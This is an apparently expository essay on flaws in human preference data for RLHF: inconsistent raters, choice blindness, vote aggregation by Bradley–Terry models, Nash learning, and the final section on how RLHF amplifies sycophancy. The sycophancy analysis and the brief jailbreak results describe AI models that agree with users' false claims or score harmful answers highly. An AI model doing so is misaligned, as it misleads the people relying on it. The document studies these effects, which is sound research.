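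The cleanest evidence is 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person who wrote "Hello" scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody has a stable view about a greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as ratings of the Kanye West answer, which can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind. Four looked like misreadings, including one in which a person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that just repeated the question. The last case seemed to be a real opinion that hadn't settled.

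This is a small sample, and the classification is partly circular. The content of an exchange strongly influenced its category, which helps explain why all 18 cases of small talk were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers also chose the cases because they were inconsistent, so the figure of 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. But whatever the person was thinking, 10, 50 and 100 can't all be measurements of how good that greeting was.

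The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency differently. They compared how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 could mean that the rater scored at random. It could also mean that the rater judged each request by its seriousness rather than its theme, and PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts ranging from benign to very harmful.

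The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. The appendix describes repeatedly drawing five raters and taking their majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Those are 11% and 7% of the 150 prompts, and 18.6% is suspiciously close to their sum. Unless the published figure is based on fewer prompts, removing inconsistent raters probably changes closer to one verdict in ten. Even that rate is partly due to the dataset, which favours borderline prompts where a vote of five could easily go either way.

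The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and isn't just noise. They may be right, but random scores on a 100-point scale average about 50, so careless raters would also look lenient about prompts that most people score above 50.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

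If raters construct their preferences, asking them to explain each choice may not expose the flimsy ones, because people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the pictures. The participants missed 87% of the switches at the time and went on to explain why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this experiment to test how far raters' explanations can be trusted.

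Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

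One participant compared answers to the question of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, and chose one about the planet Venus becoming associated with the devil. The page then showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Most of the explanations were less striking than that:

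| What the explanation contained | Swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 (9%) |
| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 (21%) |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

So people clearly defended the wrong answer in about a fifth of the swaps. More often, they described the answer they had really chosen, apparently without noticing that it was no longer on the screen. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since nine who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. AI models first sorted the explanations, with manual checks, so the boundaries between the categories are a little uncertain.

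The experiment shows that people can forget within seconds which of two unfamiliar texts they preferred and still give a fluent reason. This fits the findings of Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, and is a good reason not to treat a rater's written explanation as proof that they chose carefully.

The 91% measures how often people missed a swap and shouldn't be read as the share of preference data that is wrong. Ordinary training records the original click, not whatever appears on a later page. Missing a swap also doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. A person might compare two answers carefully, pick the better one for good reasons, and then lose track of which it was once only one remained on the screen. To test whether the choices were arbitrary, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again and let them choose again, which the paper leaves to future work.

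### Which errors cancel out

People usually defend imperfect ratings by saying that mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons, which is nearly true if the mistakes are random. Suppose raters would choose the tutor's praise over its balanced comment 62% of the time if they always paid attention, but they click at random in a fifth of comparisons. They then choose praise 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 50% of the time, or about 60%. The gap in reward shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, and collecting more data won't restore it. But praise still gets the higher reward, and a developer who knows how often raters click at random can correct for it, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed a rate of 10%.

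Now suppose that in 40% of comparisons the rater has no real preference and always picks the praise because it is more pleasant to read. In the other 60%, the rater does have a preference, which favours the balanced comment 63% of the time. Praise still wins 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.37, or 62% of the choices, so the reward model learns the wrong order. More data only brings the measured share closer to 62%, typically within about five points with a hundred comparisons and within half a point with ten thousand. Training then amplifies the error. At β = 4, the result is the tutor that responds with praise 82% of the time.

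So a non-attitude does little harm if the rater chooses at random, but it does harm if something about the answers sways the choice. Shoppers who saw no difference between the stockings leaned towards the right-hand side, and developers can cancel that kind of bias by shuffling the order of the answers. (In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters showed no bias towards the first or second answer.) Shuffling can't cancel a preference for longer or warmer answers, because an answer keeps its length and warmth wherever it appears.

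Both kinds of error appear in the table of equivalent prompts. More than a fifth of people gave very different scores to the two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, but the differences went in both directions and the averages are almost equal. A similar share of people gave very different scores to the two reactor prompts, but those averages are 15 points apart. Adding more raters would help with the app prompts, but for the reactor prompts it would mostly measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

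Statisticians already have ways to model inconsistent judgments, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each rater or each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that a missing preference, a constructed one and a misreading each need a different remedy. When each rater judges each pair only once, a 62% majority also looks the same whether it comes from weak preferences, from firm preferences mixed with coin flips, or from a pull towards pleasant comments. Telling these apart requires better data, such as answers to repeated or reworded questions. Even then, statistics can't show whether the betting student's choices or his prices were the true preference. Someone has to decide which method of asking comes closer to what the teacher wants to know.

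Some raters weren't paying attention, as the scores for replies that only repeated the question suggest. But inattention doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues say that they persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that raters who re-read the text agreed with other raters more often, as one would expect if care helps, but that those who went back and forth between the two answers agreed less often. These raters were paying attention, and probably found the choice hard.

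The best reason for optimism is that people judge clear-cut comparisons fairly consistently. In the retest, people were more likely to repeat a "much better" judgment than a "slightly better" one, though they still failed to repeat "much better" judgments about a quarter of the time. The researchers dropped the "slightly better" judgments when they trained and tested their reward model. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that pairs with conflicting results tended to be closer in quality. These findings are more reassuring about teaching a model to prefer a coherent answer to a garbled one than about teaching a capable model, whose answers may all be competent and differ mainly in tone or judgment.

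Checking a rater's consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether using these checks to filter or reweight the data produces a better reward model. Repeating items also wouldn't reveal a rater who consistently applies the wrong standard. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and another always takes it to mean "informative", both will pass every retest.

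## What is lost when conflicting judgments become one score

Two raters can each give the same answers every time they are retested and still disagree with each other. Fitting one reward model to both raters' choices requires resolving that disagreement. The Bradley–Terry model does this by treating all the comparisons as the choices of one person who occasionally makes mistakes. If 40% of raters reject an answer, the fitted model is the same whether they rejected it by mistake or on purpose.

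Suppose the writing tutor's raters make no mistakes but disagree with each other. From best to worst, 60% of them rank the three comments praise, balanced, blunt. The other 40% think empty praise is the worst thing a tutor can offer, so they rank the comments balanced, blunt, praise.

### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what happens in such cases. When raters differ in ways that the data don't record, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This average is the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For the tutor, each row below gives the share of raters who prefer that comment to each of the others:

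| Comment | Over praise | Over balanced | Over blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced comment gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer praise to it.

Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher actual average must get the higher score. For the tutor, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for balanced, 0 for praise and −1.24 for blunt. These scores imply that praise beats balanced 42% of the time and blunt 78% of the time. The actual rate is 60% in both cases, which the predictions match only on average.

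Without the blunt comment, which no rater ranks first, praise beats balanced 60–40 and gets the higher score, although no rater has changed their mind. At β = 4, the ideal tutor trained on all three comments gives the balanced one 85% of the time. If blunt comments never come up, in rating or in use, the ideal tutor gives praise 75% of the time.

The scores also depend on how often raters see the blunt comment. If developers draw the pairs at random from the tutor's own output, the balanced comment scores higher than the praise when more than 20% of comments are blunt, and lower when fewer are. The base policy in this example is blunt exactly 20% of the time, so the two tie.

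Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that applies social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into group decisions. They note that language models make this problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Ten versions of one blunt comment count as ten competing answers. A developer can correct for this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide how similar answers must be before they get less weight.

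The Borda count is a defensible rule because it favours answers that most people find acceptable, such as the balanced comment, which is nobody's last choice, over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say it rewards blandness. But developers mostly don't choose the rule, and a minor technical decision can change it. Many of them take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores, treating the minority's choices as noise. Praise then beats both alternatives and ranks first.

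Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60% who like praise still rank it first but falsely put the blunt comment second and the balanced one last, the balanced comment's average falls from 70% to 40% and praise wins. Paid raters who never see the trained model have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. In practice, one network scores all answers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can break even the simplest guarantee, that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the fitted model gives it the higher score. The guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

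### How much people care

Votes record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

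Votes alone can't show whether information about the grant helps users on average. Suppose it annoys 80% of users, leaving each 1 point worse off, and benefits the other 20% by 50 points each. The average user gains 9.2 points. If it benefited the 20% by only 2 points each, the average user would lose 0.4. The votes would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, however many comparisons it receives. The Bradley–Terry ranking matches average benefit when people's differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, but the grant example clearly doesn't meet that condition.

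The same researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings is also dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

The hidden difference can also lie in the raters' instructions. For one published dataset, Anthropic told some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others to choose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, and tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness. The model trained on both did so 25% of the time, because a harmful answer is often very helpful to the person who asked for it.

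Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Developers can then mark an answer down if the bottom of its range is low. In one version, this cut the jailbreak figure from 32% to 13% with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The method can show that raters are divided over an answer, so a cautious developer can steer away from it, but it doesn't show what divides them or which side is right.

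### Majorities that go in circles

With three groups of raters, the majority preferences may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the tutor's raters rank the comments, from best to worst, as praise, balanced, blunt. Another third rank them balanced, blunt, praise, and the rest rank them blunt, praise, balanced. Two-thirds of raters then prefer praise to balanced, two-thirds prefer balanced to blunt, and two-thirds prefer blunt to praise. The arithmetic is the same as for the single rater whose ranking kept changing, but here each rater has a settled ranking and the cycle appears only when their preferences are combined. Again, no set of scores fits these preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three comments the same score.

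Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worry that a quirk of the data can break a tie between the rewards for different answers. A policy trained simply to maximise the reward will then give the favoured answer almost every time, so people who preferred another answer will rarely get it.

How serious this is depends on the optimisation pressure. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, praise scores only about 0.013 points higher than balanced. At β = 4, training raises the odds of praise over balanced by about 5%, which is too little to notice. So near-ties do little damage unless the pressure is extreme or the reward model overestimates the gap.

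### Why raters disagree

Real reward models seem to exaggerate such gaps. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two public datasets in which at least three people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

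The researchers read samples of these pairs and worked out likely reasons for the disagreement. A pair could have more than one. The most common were:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
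| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Two raters can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong. For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). In one answer the AI described itself as a reliable database, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

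Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want rather than mistakes. The table supports this, but not conclusively, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs. Without retests, it is also unclear how much of the disagreement is stable.

A reward model could at least register disagreement among raters by giving the two answers similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard models scored the answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Skywork, a leading public reward model at the time, gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of winning when the raters agreed, and a 76% chance when most raters had called the pair a tie. Taking majority votes before training encourages this, because a 60–40 split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous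 vote. The problem remained, however, when the researchers trained models on every individual judgment. Models that predicted a spread of scores were better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

### Other ways to combine judgments

One alternative is to stop using scores. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it doesn't place the answers on one scale. The researchers then look for what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy.

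For three equal groups whose majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is to give each comment a third of the time. If the first group grows to 34%, the mixture shifts only slightly, to 34% praise, 32% balanced and 34% blunt, and optimising harder never turns it into constant praise. Swamy and colleagues reach the same kind of mixture with a simpler method. They sample several attempts from one policy, compare them in pairs, and reward each attempt by its share of wins. On simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, their method found the mixture, while training with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour.

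Mixing spreads the disappointment but doesn't give each student the right comment. Someone who needs reassurance is as likely to get the blunt comment as someone who asked for it. When one answer beats every rival, Nash learning without a distance penalty doesn't mix at all. With the original two groups, praise beats both other comments 60–40, so the method always gives praise, which 40% of raters rank last. This result doesn't depend on whether the blunt comment is an option, but it isn't the compromise that the Borda count found.

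The practical evidence for Nash learning was limited in 2024. On a text-summarising task, an AI judge preferred summaries from the best of several Nash learning models to those from an RLHF model about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues said that the comparison was hard to make fair and was not meant to show that their method was superior.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much value to users any of these methods can lose. They assume each user values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any allowed policy could achieve to the average value the method's policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means users might get half the average value that was possible.

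Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. One special answer is worth 1 to a fifth of them and 0 to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to the majority and 0 to the minority. The majority only slightly prefers the other answers, so its members still choose the special answer 38% of the time. Since the minority almost always chooses it, it wins 50% of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly. The special answer has an average value of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but if each user makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others.

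For users who choose this sharply, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, and Nash learning achieves that figure. RLHF without a penalty for distance from the base policy can have higher distortion, but it never exceeds about 6.4. With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially as users' choices become sharper.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one is contrived because it needs raters to compare answers very unlike those the base policy usually produces. Developers often sample the pairs from the base policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their measure also assumes that a utility of 1 is worth the same for everyone. This simplifies the math, but it is also a moral judgment. Still, the example of the special answer shows that a better voting rule can't recover information that the raters' comparisons don't contain.

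Developers could therefore collect more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person, instead of one, can be enough to identify the kinds of rater in a population, given some assumptions about how preferences vary. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Developers can also give up on a single policy and fit separate reward models to groups of raters, or adjust a shared one to each user. The tutor could then praise students who want praise and be frank with the others. This resolves much of the disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' table, since a user who likes short answers could have them. But it works less well for refusals, which also affect other people, and Halpern and colleagues note the concern that a personalised model will reinforce what each user already thinks. A student who wants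 praise may also be the one who most needs to hear about the lost argument.

### One rater, several possible goals

Suppose the developer avoids disagreement between raters by training the tutor on feedback from only one, whose habits never change. She chooses praise over the balanced comment 62% of the time. She may want students to feel encouraged, and find that praise does this slightly better. Or she may want them to improve, and believe the balanced comment helps more, but be swayed by how kind the praise sounds.

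She chooses praise over the balanced comment 62% of the time, which again implies a gap of 0.5 in reward. If she wants encouragement, she may value praise 0.5 points higher and have no bias. If she wants improvement, she may value the balanced comment 1 point higher but be biased toward praise by 1.5 points out of kindness. Both cases predict exactly the same choices, so her choices can determine only the sum of her values and her bias. With β = 4 and blunt comments left aside, a tutor trained on her values alone would give praise 82% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

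More comparisons of this kind won't show whether a rater wants warmth or is merely distracted by it. If the developer showed her two versions of the same advice, one warm and one cool, and she picked the warm one, that would confirm only that warmth affects her choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. It describes a person as a goal combined with a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions, with all its biases. An observer who knew exactly what someone would do in every possible situation could still attribute any goal to that person, by choosing a planner that would turn that goal into the same actions.

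Scientists who face many explanations for the same facts usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this standard, some of the best explanations of the rater's behaviour are absurd:

| Her goal | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
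| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing at all | She acts this way whatever her goal is |

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation needs more, because it has to include which biases she has, how strong they are and when they apply. Any realistic explanation can also be turned into another that is almost as simple, by reversing both her goal and how she pursues it. If she really wants students to improve and is partly swayed by kindness, the reversed explanation is that she wants them to get worse and is very bad at making that happen.

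Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversal, assuming a reasonable choice of programming language. They conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex. In support, they argue that human biases are intricate and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of them.

The problem remains even though nobody would believe the explanations in the table, because people reject them using what they already know about human beings, not anything in the rater's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs normative assumptions and argue that some are always necessary. The rater's case is also harder than the absurd ones, since wanting kindness and being swayed by it are both ordinary.

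### Outcomes, decisions and hints

Raters can apply the same goal in different ways. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) consider two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Most reward-learning methods assume that people compare the total reward within each clip, which favours the first car because it has no damage so far. The researchers expected people to favour the second because it was driven well.

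They tested this with a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Each move costs money, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. After learning the rules, 50 people made 1,812 choices between pairs of clips. Random guessing would give each of their choices a probability of 50%. A model that assumes people compare the total money gained or lost in each clip gave their choices a typical probability of about 54%, and one that assumes they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving gave about 57%.

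Neither assumption predicts people very well. The game was also artificial, and the researchers had taught the players its rewards. With all the data, both assumptions led to near-perfect driving. Assuming that people judge by decisions mainly helped when there were fewer comparisons.

The distinction matters more when luck is involved. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win 11 points or lose 10, so it gains half a point on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose half a point instead. Someone who judges outcomes and makes no mistakes prefers a win to not playing, and not playing to a loss, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so their choices can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges decisions would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and reject it when the prize is 9.

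The tutor's raters face a similar choice between judging the outcome of a comment and judging the decision behind it. The tutor might guess that a strange essay is meant to be funny, comment on it accordingly, and happen to be right. A rater who judges the outcome will prefer that comment to one that first asks what the student intended, while a rater who judges the decision may prefer the question. If the developer assumes raters are judging decisions when they are judging outcomes, the tutor may learn to guess instead of asking.

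Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a virtual robot to bake a cake, and found that the teachers used rewards to hint at what the robot should do next as well as to judge what it had just done. James MacGlashan and colleagues reported in 2017 that feedback on an action also depends on how the learner has been behaving. For example, a teacher may praise a beginner for an action but stop once it becomes routine.

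If a teacher praises improvement, an algorithm that maximizes praise will learn the wrong lesson, because it can receive more praise by getting worse and then improving again. Users who click a thumbs-up during a long conversation have more opportunity to praise improvement than raters who compare two finished answers, because those raters don't watch the model learn.

### What assumptions about error can do

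One reply is that developers don't need to consider every conceivable kind of error, because people make recognisable mistakes and reasonable assumptions about them should rule out most of the wrong goals. Armstrong and Mindermann broadly agree, and write that their result is "no reason for despair". They cite researchers who infer a person's goal together with specific biases, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead.

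How much an observer can infer about a person's preferences from their choices depends on what the observer assumes about how the person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option, because someone who always takes the best option reveals little about the rest.

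We can learn more about a person's preferences if we make a stronger assumption, that they never stop making mistakes but make serious ones less often than minor ones, in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. How often they make each choice then shows how much they value it compared with the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have conjectures but no proof for two of the weaker aims in this setting, such as finding only the best option.

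That stronger assumption fails for the rater who is swayed by kindness. Her errors don't depend only on how serious they are, because they all favor kinder responses. An observer who assumes they do will mistake this bias for something she values. A developer could instead assume that warmth is always a distraction. This would correct the tutor's praise for the uneven essay, but it would be wrong for the student who nearly gave up after the last harsh comment.

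People handle this sort of problem every day when they judge what others want and where others went wrong. Their judgments often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions. A language model has read an enormous number of such judgments, so it can probably tell which explanation of a rater's choices most people would find sensible. This may be the most promising way to narrow down the possible explanations, but it assumes that people are mostly right when they write about one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures, and that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values, as one would expect if people construct some preferences on the spot.

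A developer can also check the rater's choices against other evidence, such as whether students who receive balanced comments write better essays a month later. This could show that the rater's choices don't help students improve, but the teacher still has to decide whether the tutor should put improvement above kindness. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model without asking the teacher in effect make that decision themselves, because fitting the model makes every consistent tendency in the ratings part of the goal, including any tendency to favor answers that agree with the user.

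## How raters' liking for agreement passes to the model

A student writing about fitness tells the tutor that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and asks whether their paragraph explains this clearly. Muscle can't turn into fat, and the tutor can either go along with the claim or correct it. Suppose the tutor's base policy agrees with the claim 30% of the time, and raters shown one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time.

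Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe two stages by which raters' liking for agreement passes to the model. First, the raters' comparisons give agreeing answers a higher reward than correcting ones. Training then makes agreement more common if agreeing answers are over-represented among the base policy's high-reward answers. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false claim that the user has stated or implied. They exclude mistakes the tutor would have made without any hint from the student, which they call failures of competence.

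### How ratings set the reward gap

To learn whether raters prefer agreement to correction, a reward model needs pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Pairs in which both answers agree only teach it which kind of agreement raters prefer.

Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias on a mixed pair by the logarithm of the odds that they prefer the agreeing answer. They average this over the mixed pairs that the base policy would produce:

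B = average of log( P(rater prefers agreement) / P(rater prefers correction) )

For the tutor, log(0.62 / 0.38) is about 0.49. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, agreeing answers will on average score exactly B higher than corrections.

B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 62% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 0.5% of the time. Raters still prefer agreement in 56% of mixed pairs, but the absurd answers lower B to −0.09.

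Raters may favour answers that agree with a student, whether the student attacks a policy or defends it. This bias is different from leaning towards one side of a debate, so a developer who balances the data between the two sides will still end up with a reward model that scores agreement highly.

The reward model may also add its own bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on five features, including length, jargon and sycophancy, and found that the models significantly favoured these features and matched human preferences poorly.

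### How the gap changes the policy

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. In the formula for the ideal trained policy, call e^(β × r) an answer's weight, so that Z is the average weight of the base policy's answers. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the probability of agreement by exactly

Cov(A, e^(β × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the base policy. It is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than corrections. Because A is either 0 or 1, the change also equals

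p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's probability of agreeing, M₁ is the average weight of its agreeing answers and M₀ is the average weight of its corrections.

For the tutor, give every agreeing answer a reward of 0.5 and every correction a reward of 0:

| | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an agreeing answer | e^1 = 2.72 | e^2 = 7.39 |
| Agreement: 0.3 × weight | 0.82 | 2.22 |
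| Correction: 0.7 × 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total (Z) | 1.52 | 2.92 |
| Trained policy agrees | 0.82 / 1.52 = 54% | 2.22 / 2.92 = 76% |

The covariance formula gives the same result. At β = 2, agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%. The tutor now agrees with the student more often than it corrects them.

When the pressure is weak, e^(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the change is approximately

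β × Cov(A, r) = β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreement − average reward for correction)

The mean-gap condition says that, for a small enough β, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, and falls if they have a lower one. At β = 0.1, the tutor's agreement rises by about one point.

Average rewards can mislead under stronger pressure, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls from 30% to 26%. At β = 2 it rises to 71%, and nearly all of those agreeing answers are the charming kind. The reverse can also happen, when a few excellent corrections score high enough to outweigh agreement that has the better average. A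 developer who compares only the average rewards would miss both cases.

Developers can also apply pressure without training by drawing N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. A similar result holds for this method. Agreement changes by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, even by 0.01, the tutor would correct the student only when all N draws were corrections. With four draws, it would agree 1 − 0.7⁴ of the time, or 76%. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually weaker.

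### Why a well-informed model barely moves

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base policy agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. A model that is sure muscle can't turn into fat, whatever the student thinks, produces very few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. With the same reward gap of 0.5, the results are:

| Base policy agrees | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
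|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |

Shapira and colleagues write that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. That is fair for the first two columns, but training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same amount in every row (about 7 at β = 4 and 148 at β = 10), so strong enough training makes even a confident model likely to agree. The most vulnerable claims are probably those the model is unsure about, such as difficult questions, matters of judgment, and anything it would get right alone but becomes less certain of once a user disagrees.

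### Why raters might prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may prefer answers that agree with the user. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive and may spare the user embarrassment, so a rater may prefer it without believing the claim. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and think the correction is wrong. Giving raters time and sources to check the facts should help with shared mistakes, but it would do little to change a preference for supportive answers.

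If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. The student who wrote the paragraph about muscle is more likely than a stranger to rate the correction poorly. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but didn't test, that models become more sycophantic when trained on feedback from people who wrote the prompts than from independent raters.

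Some evidence suggests that raters like emotional support. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public datasets. Preferred answers were more likely to validate the user's feelings and use indirect language, but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. So raters can like warmth without rewarding agreement, though a reward model might not separate the two.

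Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known early evidence on agreement itself in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human ratings, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices, with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

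No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But even a 56% to 44% preference for agreement would raise the tutor's rate of agreement from 30% to 53% at β = 4.

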